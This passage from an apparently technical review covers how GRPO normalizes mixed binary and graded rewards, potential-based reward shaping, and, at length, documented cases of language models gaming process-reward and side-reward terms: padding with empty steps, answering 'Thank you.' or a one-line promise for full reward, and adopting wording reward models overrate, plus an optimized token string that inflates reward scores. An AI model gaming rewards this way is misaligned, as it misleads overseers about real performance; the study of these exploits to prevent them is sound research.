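If the score differs for an irrelevant reason, such as a tidier layout, the update is just as strong. How often this happens depends on the type of graded score. A reward model gives slightly different scores to almost any two completions, so exact ties are rare and nearly every uniform group produces an update. With the share of unit tests passed, completions often tie and the update is still zero. When they don't tie, at least one test has a different result.

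*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in GRPO's estimate of a prompt's update. Other things being equal, the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples it. In a uniform group, reducing w shrinks the real differences between completions and the errors in their scores by the same factor, so only a more accurate graded score improves the ratio of real differences to errors.

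Binary rewards largely avoid this problem. In groups of eight, the standard deviation of a binary reward is either zero or between 0.33 and 0.5, so Li, Jiang and colleagues point out that dividing by it changes the relative size of updates by a factor of at most 1.51. When they averaged the reward over all the people who had answered a request, it became fractional, and a title named by one person out of 40 could get the same advantage as a title named by all 40. The run whose KL divergence reached 47 used this averaged reward, but such amplification does not always lead to collapse. Another model trained without trouble on the same reward, in runs that also controlled the length of the lists, and did as well as with the binary version over three random seeds.

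In *MDP-GRPO*, Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) describe the problem for instructions with up to six requirements, such as a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase. Their graded reward is the share of requirements a completion meets. Small differences in this share can produce large advantages, an effect they call low-variance amplification, while exact ties produce no update. Tao and colleagues report that simply blending a correctness check with a reward-model score often destabilized training. They instead use the check to bound the score.

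### How the remedies change the example

Developers can change the division, normalize the rewards separately or drop the uniform groups. The table applies these remedies to the example, with w = 0.01. The middle column shows the advantage of the completion that scored 0.12 when all four are wrong. The right-hand column shows the advantage of a correct completion when the other three in its group are wrong and all four have the same graded score.

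| Method | Best of four wrong completions | One correct completion of four |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no constant in the denominator | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| GRPO, constant of 0.000001 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| GRPO, constant of 0.0001 | 0.80 | 1.73 |
| GRPO, constant of 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.69 |
| No division | 0.00015 | 0.75 |
| Division by a batch-wide standard deviation of 0.4 | 0.0004 | 1.88 |
| Separate normalization, before any rescaling | 0.017 | 1.73 |
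| Discarding groups with uniform binary rewards | No update | 1.73 |

GRPO software adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a constant of 0.000001 in its code, and Li, Jiang and colleagues used 0.0001. In the example, using the larger constant instead of the smaller one reduces the near-tie's advantage from 1.71 to 0.80. So two teams could publish the same reward formula with the same weight and still train on quite different updates.

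A constant of 0.01 reduces the advantage more than a hundredfold in the near-tie but by only 2% in the real success. It acts as a soft threshold, so differences well above it keep nearly their full effect and those well below it almost vanish. It also gives w some influence again, since a larger weight raises the graded differences above the threshold. But the constant suppresses small differences whether they are noise or early progress.

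Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues instead cap the advantages after the division. The cap limits the largest updates, but it cannot separate a near-tie from a real success because the division has already given them identical advantages. They therefore mix in a second advantage that compares each completion with a fixed standard of half the requirements. For an instruction with four requirements, a completion that meets one gets −1, one that meets two gets 0 and one that meets all four gets 2, before the cap. If every completion in a group meets only one requirement, the update then moves the model away from all of those completions. The full method, which also samples at several temperatures, raised the rate of meeting every requirement by up to 5% over GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model.

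### Omitting the division

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. They were concerned with a bias between questions, not with mixed rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. With a binary reward and eight completions, a question with one success gets about 50% more weight than one with four.

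In the Dr. GRPO paper's test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a binary reward, the method matched GRPO's accuracy and produced much shorter wrong answers. Dr. GRPO removes both GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards and its division of each completion's update by length. Dividing by length spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer thinly over its tokens, so removing that step probably explains the shorter answers. The test is therefore weak evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

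Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested the division on its own, using models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On easy problems, where the model soon answered almost everything correctly, omitting the division made training more stable and the model more accurate. On hard problems it made little difference. They got the best results by subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *TRiMS* (2026) uses the same method to stop groups with a single success from producing outsized updates.

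A batch-wide divisor keeps the relative sizes of the rewards, so w has its intended effect across groups. But the divisor can become small. If 99% of the completions in a batch are correct, the batch's standard deviation is 0.1, and one wrong answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of about −8.8, compared with −2.6 when dividing by the group's own standard deviation.

Other experiments found little or no benefit from changing the divisor. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's account of training its reasoning models, found no significant difference between dividing by the group's standard deviation, normalizing over a smaller batch and not normalizing. In Li, Jiang and colleagues' experiments on a 2-billion-parameter model, dividing by the group's standard deviation scored 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher than dividing by the batch's. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues on theoretical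 grounds that dividing by the group's standard deviation can speed up learning when the prompts differ a lot, but should help little once only a few similar prompts remain.

Omitting the division can do more damage when there are several rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, using a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs per method, the model produced the correct format in 76.3% of test answers with GRPO and 0% without the division, compared with 4.7% before training. Accuracy was only slightly lower without the division, at 29.3% rather than 30.2%.

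Liu, Dong and colleagues interpret this as instability, but the different ranges of the two rewards may explain it. The correctness reward can vary six times as much as the format reward, so it dominates the raw sum. When the program divides by the standard deviation, groups whose responses tie on correctness give a full-size update for format. This division also turns small scoring errors into large updates, but it may be how this model learned the format.

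Omitting the division by the standard deviation also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the advantages. *Plan-R1* (2025), which applies language-model methods to trajectory planning, omits the division because unsafe situations produced more varied rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation gave those situations less weight. It warns that the KL penalty can then dominate and hold back learning, so it multiplies the advantages by a fixed constant to compensate.

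### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues propose calculating an advantage for each reward and adding the results afterwards. Their method, GDPO, computes

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂

and then normalizes these sums over the batch. A₁ and A₂ are the ordinary GRPO advantages for each reward on its own. They designed it to preserve distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two completions and two binary rewards. If one completion earns neither reward, GRPO gives the same pair of advantages whether the other earns one or both. GDPO gives advantages twice as large when it earns both.

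In the example with four wrong completions, the binary advantages are all zero, and the weight w = 0.01 reduces the graded advantages from −0.58 and 1.73 to −0.006 and 0.017. The weight now has the effect the developer intended, although the final normalization over the batch can enlarge these values when few groups contain a success. If no group in the batch has mixed binary rewards, this normalization cancels w completely.

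The drawback of separate normalization is that it amplifies small differences in the graded score in mixed groups too. Suppose the weights are equal, the first completion is correct, and the graded scores are again 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12. The correct completion gets 1.73 for correctness and −0.58 for its graded score, while the wrong completion that scored 0.12 gets −0.58 and 1.73. Both total 1.15, so training reinforces them equally. Ordinary GRPO with equal weights would give the correct completion 1.73 and that wrong one −0.55. If the graded score is noisy, separate normalization is safe only when the score's weight is small.

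In the tool-calling experiment, GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8%, and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. The gains were smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, where accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9% and correct formatting from 81.6% to 82.2%. On programming problems with a graded reward for tests passed and a length reward, GDPO's average share of tests passed was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four test sets. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, both methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's code had fewer bugs.

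GDPO's largest reported gain over GRPO was in mathematics, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% on AIME problems after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mostly prevented the drop in accuracy that occurred with GRPO. GDPO also cut the share of answers over the length limit from 91.5% to 6.5%. Both rewards were binary, so the experiment provides evidence about combining objectives but not about graded scores.

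Even with separate normalization, changing a reward's weight did not always change the model's behavior much. When Liu, Dong and colleagues lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers barely changed under either method. They attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward. Some GDPO runs also failed to converge without the final normalization over the batch. Verma lists GDPO among the ideas that failed.

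### Discarding uniform groups

DAPO, another variant of GRPO that Bay and Yearick analyze, drops uniform groups and samples more prompts to fill the batch. With a binary reward, the dropped groups provide no learning signal, so replacing them makes each update more informative.

Filtering requires extra sampling. Filling a batch with 64 useful groups of eight takes about 190 groups on average at a success rate of 5%, and about 1,600 at 0.5%. In Li, Jiang and colleagues' experiments, this kind of filtering tripled the time per step and improved the existing method by only about 0.2 percentage points.

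With a mixed reward, the filter's effect depends on which reward it checks. If it checks the sum, it keeps groups whose graded scores differ only slightly, so the amplification remains. If it checks the binary reward, it removes the amplified noise, but it also removes the all-wrong groups, where the graded score could have helped a model that has not yet found a solution. A model with no successes would have no groups left to train on. A developer who wants the graded score only for discovery could discard the all-correct groups and keep the all-wrong ones. That would prevent small differences in the graded score from penalizing correct answers, but the all-wrong groups would still amplify errors in that score.

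## When an added reward changes which policy is best

An added reward can harm a model even when its scores are accurate and the updates contain no noise. Training optimizes for the policy with the highest average total reward, and with a second reward included, that may not be the policy that solves the task most often. In 1999, three researchers worked out which added rewards can never cause this problem, but few of the partial-credit rewards used for language models are among them.

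### The bicycle that rode in circles

In the classic example, from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, because it earned a reward on part of each circle and received no penalty on the rest.

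Klassen's 2016 lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates the problem with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the last, which reaches the goal and gives 100. If every move toward the goal earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip earns 1. Going straight to the goal earns 106 and ends the episode, while moving back and forth forever earns an unlimited total.

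The remedy is to give the four positions the values 0, 3, 6 and 9, and to add the change in value to the reward for every move. A step forward still earns the bonus of 3, but a step back now loses 3, so a round trip has a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this remedy works in general. Let Φ, the potential function, assign a number to every state. When an action leads from state s to state s′, the added reward is

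F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any Φ.

The proof adds up F over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and the last each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the potential at the end is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode started. Every policy's expected reward therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. As Klassen notes, near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

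The end potential can be nonzero if every episode ends in the same state. In the bicycle example, the goal has a potential of 9, which adds the same 9 to every ride that reaches it. Text can end in many different states, so every finished completion must have the same potential, usually zero.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the original reward by a positive constant, any change that is not potential-based can produce a suboptimal policy on some task, though not necessarily on every task. For example, a bonus of 0.1 for putting the answer in a box is not potential-based, but a model that is always correct and always uses the box is optimal with or without the bonus.

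### Why the added reward cancels in GRPO

In text generation, where γ is usually 1, a potential function assigns a score to the prompt and to every unfinished continuation, and zero to every finished one. The table shows two wrong completions of the same prompt, each with three steps.

| | Potential of the prompt | After step 1 | After step 2 | At the end | Added rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
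| Completion 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2, −0.3, −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Completion 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3, 0.3, −0.9 | −0.3 |

The second completion came much closer to a solution, but both totals are −0.3, the negative of the prompt's potential. Every completion in a GRPO group starts from the same prompt, so subtracting the group mean removes this amount. When each completion receives a single score, the advantages are therefore exactly the same as with the binary reward alone. The potential-based reward doesn't change which policy is best, but only because it has no effect on training, and a group of wrong answers still gives no update.

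Potential-based shaping can have an effect if the training program credits each step separately, for example with the sum of all rewards from that step onward. The potentials cancel again, leaving the binary reward minus the potential of the text before the step. The last step of completion 1 then gets −0.2 and the last step of completion 2 gets −0.9. If both completions had ended in correct answers, these steps would have received 0.8 and 0.1. The potential acts as a baseline, like the one that PPO's second network estimates. The penalty for a wrong answer is larger when the text before the step was promising, and the reward for a correct answer is larger when it was not.

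This still leaves the average update unchanged, because the program subtracts a potential that is fixed before the model writes the step. A good potential reduces gradient noise, but a model with no chance of success still has an average update of zero. To push such a model toward promising text, the program has to truncate the sum of rewards, for example by crediting each step only with its own change in potential. Methods that use differences between estimated success rates do this, and the theorem does not cover them.

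Normalization can also break the cancellation. *DeepSeekMath*'s step-level method subtracts the mean of all step scores in the group before adding them up. For example, two wrong completions, one with three steps and one with six, might each have added rewards that total −0.3. The mean over the nine steps is −0.067, so subtracting it raises the shorter completion's total by 0.2, to −0.1, and the longer one's by 0.4, to 0.1. The update to the first step then favors the longer completion only because it has more steps.

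### How partial credit can reverse a ranking

Yang and colleagues describe reward shaping as a way to speed up learning without substantially altering the optimal policy. Partial credit usually doesn't guarantee this. If the potential of a finished text is its graded score instead of zero, the added rewards total that score minus the prompt's potential. A graded reward therefore amounts to potential-based shaping without the zero final potential that preserves the optimal policy.

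Consider a model with two approaches to a programming problem. Approach A handles only the common cases, so it always earns a graded score of 0.6 and is never correct. Approach B attempts a general solution, which is correct half the time and otherwise earns 0. With the mixed reward

r = (1 − w) × binary + w × graded

approach A earns 0.6w on average. Approach B earns 0.5 for any w, because a correct program gets full marks on both terms. Approach A therefore wins once w exceeds 5/6, although it never solves the problem.

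The threshold equals B's success rate divided by A's graded score, so it falls below 5/6 as the problem gets harder. If B succeeds 5% of the time, A ranks above B once w exceeds 1/12, or about 0.08. A small weight is therefore enough to reverse the ranking on hard problems, which is where developers most want a dense reward.

A correct program still gets the highest possible score, so a model that could always write one could not score higher with A. The ranking reverses because training compares the approaches based on how well the model can currently carry them out. If A scores higher early on, the model tries B less often and has fewer chances to improve at it. But A can also be a useful step toward a solution, as partly correct programs were for Sun and colleagues' model. A reversed ranking does the most harm when the graded term stays in place until the end of training.

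Some partial-credit scores are only loosely related to success. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards a failed attempt based on the average similarity between its code and the code of successful attempts. Code that fails because of one line can still be very similar to code that works, so a policy that reliably produces failing near copies could earn more reward than one that sometimes succeeds.

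The weight of the added reward also mattered in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use a search engine. Giving more weight to a reward for relevant search results lowered the model's final performance but hardly changed the training curves. This could happen because the added reward changed which policy was best, or because the relevance score was noisy.

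### Potential-based shaping in language models

The most detailed recent test, *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026), deliberately gives up the guarantee that the added reward leaves the best policy unchanged. It trains agents on long computer tasks, such as building a clean database from six months of messy retail records. The software creates the correct database first and then corrupts the files the agent receives, which provides a correct version of each intermediate stage. After every turn, a program compares the agent's files with these stages and computes a potential between 0 and 1, which falls if the agent destroys finished work.

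The agent's total reward is 1 for passing the final check plus 0.25 times the potential of its final files. Breaking and repairing the same file earns no extra reward, which rules out the bicycle agent's strategy. Because Hu and colleagues keep the final potential in the reward, failed attempts get different rewards and GRPO can learn from them. No failed attempt can outscore a successful one, since success earns 1.25 and failure at most 0.25.

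Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that never passes can still earn a higher average reward than one that sometimes does. An agent that always completes 90% of the work but never passes earns 0.225, while one that passes 17% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages 0.2125. Before training, their 27-billion-parameter model passed only about 3% of the training tasks, well within the range where this can happen.

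They compared reward designs on a 9-billion-parameter model, using 18 test tasks with five attempts each:

| Training reward | Mean graded test score | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 1 of 18 |
| Final check only | 0.25 | 1 of 18 |
| Final check plus the potential itself at every turn | 0.29 | 1 of 18 |
| Final check plus changes in potential | 0.29 | 2 of 18 |

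Training on the final check alone brought no improvement, while both dense rewards raised the mean score. Rewarding changes in potential had an advantage of only one task over rewarding the potential itself, which could easily be chance. Rewarding the potential at every turn also led to longer attempts, and more of them ran out of space before the agent submitted its work, as expected from a reward the agent can collect repeatedly by staying in a good state. But in this version each turn was credited only with its own reward, while in the other, earlier turns also received credit for later rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the potential-based form.

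Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim the guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but their reward does not meet its conditions. They trained a reward model to judge the quality of a model's reasoning. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1 depending on that score. Their proof treats the quality score as a potential, which should be zero once the text is finished, but they keep the finished text's score. Their potential also depends on whether the final answer will be correct, which the unfinished text does not determine.

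The new reward changes which policies are optimal. Two models that are always correct earn the same binary reward. If their quality scores are 0.9 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, they earn 0.98 and 0.90 under the new reward, so only the first can be optimal. A less accurate model can also earn more than one that is always correct. A model that is correct 90% of the time with a quality score of 0.95 earns 0.89, while one that is always correct with a quality score of 0.1 earns 0.82.

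In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the reward nevertheless raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests compared with the binary reward alone, from 32.5% to 35.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 44.0% to 46.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 20.4% to 24.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model. These gains are evidence for grading correct answers by quality, but not for potential-based shaping, because GRPO would have cancelled an added term that met the theorem's conditions, and the runs would then have differed only by chance.

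*PGPO* (2026) applies the idea to agents that act over many turns. It estimates the potential of a state from statistics on the group's attempts and uses the change in potential at each step as part of the advantage. Crediting steps separately avoids the cancellation. The classical theorem inspired this method but does not guarantee its result, because the theorem assumes a fixed potential and adds up the whole sequence of changes, whereas PGPO's estimates shift as the model learns and each change serves as a separate signal.

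### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem covers which policies are optimal, but not how quickly training will find one. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some algorithms, potential-based rewards have the same effect as different starting estimates of how much reward each action will bring. A potential can therefore speed up training if it makes those estimates more accurate, or slow it down if it adds errors that the learner has to correct. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so a potential can't affect its training in this way.

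Klassen points out that the ideal potential for each state is the reward an optimal policy would collect from there, because every mistake then lowers the reward immediately. This works less well for text, because an optimal writer could recover from almost any bad step by noticing the error and starting again. Nearly every unfinished solution would therefore have a potential of 1, and the potential would penalize only a wrong final answer, which the binary reward already does. A useful potential has to estimate a realistic model's chance of success, preferably that of the model being trained. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey, cites a finding that estimates based on a different policy were harmful. Prakash and Buvanesh's runs with stronger helper models failed in a similar way.

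Even a learner's own value estimates can become outdated when the reward changes. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a dense reward, then switched to a reward closer to the real task. With a plain switch, the average final success rate over eight runs was 0.163. In another eight runs, they tried to smooth the switch by adding a potential-based reward, with the earlier value estimates as the potential. The final success rate was 0.036, although the theorem guarantees that both versions have the same optimal policies. Wu and colleagues warn that the old estimates can be outdated or noisy in the new phase. The results varied a lot between runs, but they provide no evidence that the guarantee helped.

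The theorem also does not correct errors in the original reward. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites it to support adding a learned shaping function to a reward model's score. At best, the theorem guarantees that the best policy is the same as under the reward model alone, including any wrong answers that the reward model scores too highly.

The theorem's guarantee also doesn't hold when a developer adds up the scores from a process reward model. Four steps scoring 0.95 each total 3.8, while the same solution padded to ten steps scoring 0.8 each totals 8. The model can therefore get more reward by padding, and language models have learned to exploit step scores in practice. Rewarding the change in score between successive prefixes, as ExpRL does, removes the incentive to pad because the intermediate scores cancel. If the final score stays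 in the total, though, the model can still gain by ending with a step that the process reward model overrates.

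## How models exploit graded and step-level rewards

Researchers have found models exploiting graded and step-level rewards in several ways, including padding. Which exploit appears depends on how the developer combines the scores and how accurate the scores are. Fixing one exploit has sometimes led the model to another.

### Padding a solution with easy steps

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on competition mathematics with PPO. Adding a process reward model's step scores to the binary reward led to lower accuracy than using the binary reward alone. Completions also grew longer and contained many more steps. In one completion, the model was asked for the tenth term of a sequence and wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98 and 0.96 although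 they contain no mathematics. Later steps were single words or emoji and scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The completion received a total reward of 146, while a correct answer adds 1.

The process reward model gave the nonsense steps low but positive scores, so every extra step raised the total. Subtracting 0.5 from each score would make the emoji steps lower the total, but "Understand pattern" would still add 0.48 each time the language model wrote it.

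In another run, Gao and colleagues added a reward model that gave one score per completion. The language model did not start padding, because extra steps did not earn extra scores. Its accuracy was about the same as with the binary reward alone. The score added little information because it estimates correctness, which the binary reward already measures directly.

Gao and colleagues tested two fixes for the step scores, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and one that scores 0.20 loses 0.70. Delta drops the last step's score and rewards differences between neighboring scores, so most of the scores cancel when the rewards are added up, much as in potential-based shaping. Both fixes stabilized training on several models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Clip still encourages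 the model to write less, because a step can lose reward but never earn any, and only the binary reward then pushes the model to finish the solution.

Simpler remedies based on length did worse. Gao and colleagues compared the rewards for correct solutions with the rewards for padded versions of them. Under a length penalty, solutions with added nonsense or a repeated step still scored higher than the originals. Dividing the total reward by length also gave the padded version a higher score when it repeated the last sentence enough times. A penalty per step works only if it exceeds the reward for a padding step, and dividing by the number of steps raises a solution's score whenever the padding scores above the solution's average.

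Summed scores can also favor one kind of step over another. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a process reward model that gives sound steps positive scores and faulty steps negative ones. The model learned to plan an approach to a problem without solving it. The table shows how this can happen in a response with three sound planning steps and two faulty solution steps.

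| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Solution 1 | Solution 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step score | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Credit from summing this and later scores | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Credit from the worst step | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Training on summed scores reinforces the first two planning steps even though the attempt fails. A response that stops after the plan earns 2.4, more than the 1.6 for the whole attempt. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, training on summed scores collapsed at training step 25, even when they added a binary reward on a tenth of the problems. By training step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics tests had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

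### Avoiding mistakes by writing almost nothing

To fix this, Cheng and colleagues value a response by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get nothing, as in the last row of the table. In practice, they use an average weighted heavily toward the lowest scores. Training on a failed attempt now makes its planning steps less likely, and adding more planning steps can't raise the total.

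Adding a correct solution can't raise the score either. In the example, stopping after the plan earns 0.8, and even a perfect solution could only keep the score at 0.8. The safest response is therefore a short one with nothing to criticize. About 270 steps into a run that used only process scores, the model began to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The process reward model gave such answers high scores because it reads from left to right, so its score for a step can't reflect that no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues noticed the problem because they logged the binary reward without training on it. In every run that used only process scores, the binary reward fell sharply while the process reward rose.

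A poor choice of baseline produced a related failure. Subtracting an average score for each step penalized responses with many steps more than those with few, even when both had earned the same total. The model learned to write its whole answer as a single step, which left no separate steps to score. Calculating the baseline per token, and dividing by the maximum length instead of the response's own length, removed the incentive to use fewer steps.

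Against the empty answers, Cheng and colleagues added the binary reward on 800 of their 8,000 problems. Training then stayed about as stable as with the binary reward alone. These are the average scores on the five tests:

| Starting model | Before training | Binary reward on all problems | Process scores only | Process scores plus binary reward on a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
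| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The mixture did best on all three models while using far fewer reference answers. Its largest gain over the binary reward was on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an average of 5 points across five tests. This gain is the least convincing because 4.5 of the points come from one test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The gain on Qwen2.5-7B is spread over four of the five tests. Cheng and colleagues report scores from the best checkpoint of each run, so the scores for process rewards alone do not show the damage later in training.

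In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) saw the same exploit with a different process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They also used the worst step's score as the reward, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME. Within 100 steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which earned the full reward because it contained no error.

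*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proposes making reward models more robust by training them against a generator that introduces errors into correct steps, which the reward model learns to detect. This could help against subtle mistakes, but a response that only promises to solve the problem may contain no mistakes. To catch such a response, a process reward model would also have to judge whether it makes progress.

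In its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Cheng and colleagues cite that report when warning that training on a neural network's scores can lead to reward hacking. Their own results support this concern when process scores are used alone, but also suggest that a modest number of reference answers can contain the problem.

### Imitating the style of good reasoning

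Tiwari and colleagues also used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, as a reward model. They used only its score for the last step, so the language model could not gain by adding up many small scores. The reward still rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 as the language model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions, and accuracy on the training problems never exceeded 4%.

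To find out what the reward model was responding to, they had another language model rephrase the trained model's solutions to the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. Solutions from the untrained model scored 0.246, so rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained in training, or 43%. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the scores from a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average, so the trained model had probably learned wording that the reward model overrates. The other 57% of the gain survived rephrasing, but it doesn't reflect better mathematics either, because accuracy stayed near zero.

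These runs show how far a score can rise without any improvement in accuracy, but they are a poor test of whether process rewards can improve accuracy. A model this small solves almost no AIME problems, so a binary reward would also have had little to reinforce. Cheng and colleagues used larger models and easier problems, and training on process scores raised accuracy before the exploit appeared.

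Developers would like to detect such weaknesses before training. Tiwari and colleagues tried two tests that take less compute than training, but neither predicted the results of training well. In the first, they altered existing solutions or the questions they answered. Inserting a false assumption into a solution lowered the Qwen reward model's score by 0.78 on average, but the larger Skywork model's by only 0.15. Changing the numbers in the question lowered Qwen's score by 0.85 and Skywork's by 0.45, so both models compare a solution with its question. But substituting an unrelated question lowered the scores by only 0.32 and 0.20, respectively, and deleting the question lowered them by 0.07 and 0.20.

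In the second test, an optimizer searched for a string of tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions. A 100-token string raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on those solutions, and from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight others. The larger Skywork model's score barely changed. The Qwen model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.44, which Tiwari and colleagues describe as resistance to the attack. But a search for higher scores that ends below its starting point has failed, and better strings may exist. The Qwen model had penalized false assumptions heavily in the first test and seemed harder to exploit than the small Skywork model in the second, yet a model trained against it with reinforcement learning got a perfect score with a single sentence. A short training run that also tracks accuracy is a more reliable test.

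### Collecting the side rewards

A developer can also reward behavior that usually accompanies good answers, such as searching efficiently or following a format. Verma trained a search agent with a reward that summed five terms. The main term was the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. A second term rewarded answers supported by the retrieved passages, and three penalties discouraged excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

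After 500 steps, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on 26.8% of held-out questions. After 1,000 steps, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The agent looked fine by other measures, using about one query per question and scoring about 88% for support from the passages. Around step 1,302, training collapsed, with answers running into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

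Verma blames the structure of the reward, because the agent collected the side rewards whether or not its answer was right. Changing the weights would only change which combination of side rewards scored highest. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is between a training score and accuracy on held-out questions, so overfitting to the training questions could explain part of the gap.

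Verma's fix multiplies the side terms by a gate that depends on the F1 score:

r = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (side terms)

Here σ is the logistic function, so the gate is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 for an F1 score of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. The exploit stopped once the gate was added. An agent trained on the F1 score alone, without the side terms, began to make far too many tool calls, and its training collapsed by about step 600.

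The gate also switches off the penalties when an answer is completely wrong, so the agent isn't penalized for repeating useless searches on a question it has no chance of answering. If nearly every answer has an F1 score of zero, the side terms have almost no effect on training. In that case, Verma recommends first raising the success rate with example solutions, partial credit or easier questions.

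Format bonuses have the same weakness on a smaller scale. In some of Verma's earlier runs, the format reward climbed while accuracy stayed flat. A format is usually much easier to learn than the task, so a rising total reward may only mean that the model has learned where to put its answer. Length rewards can also mislead, as they did in Liu, Dong and colleagues' GRPO run.

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) goes further and rewards several preliminary stages of a programming task. A program earns 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. Passing tests adds as much as 0.4 more. The stages target common failures, such as programs that crash or produce no output. But a program that prints a single character earns 0.6 on every problem. A serious attempt that passes every test half the time, earning 1, and crashes the other half, earning 0.2, also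 averages 0.6. If serious attempts at a problem crash more often than that, printing something trivial earns more on average.

### Passing most of the tests

The share of unit tests passed seems safer than a format bonus as a reward, because it comes from running the program and reaches 1 only when every test passes. Li and colleagues compared this reward with a binary reward for passing all tests, keeping everything else the same. They used GRPO and RLOO, a related method that compares each completion's reward with the average reward of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of test problems.

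| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
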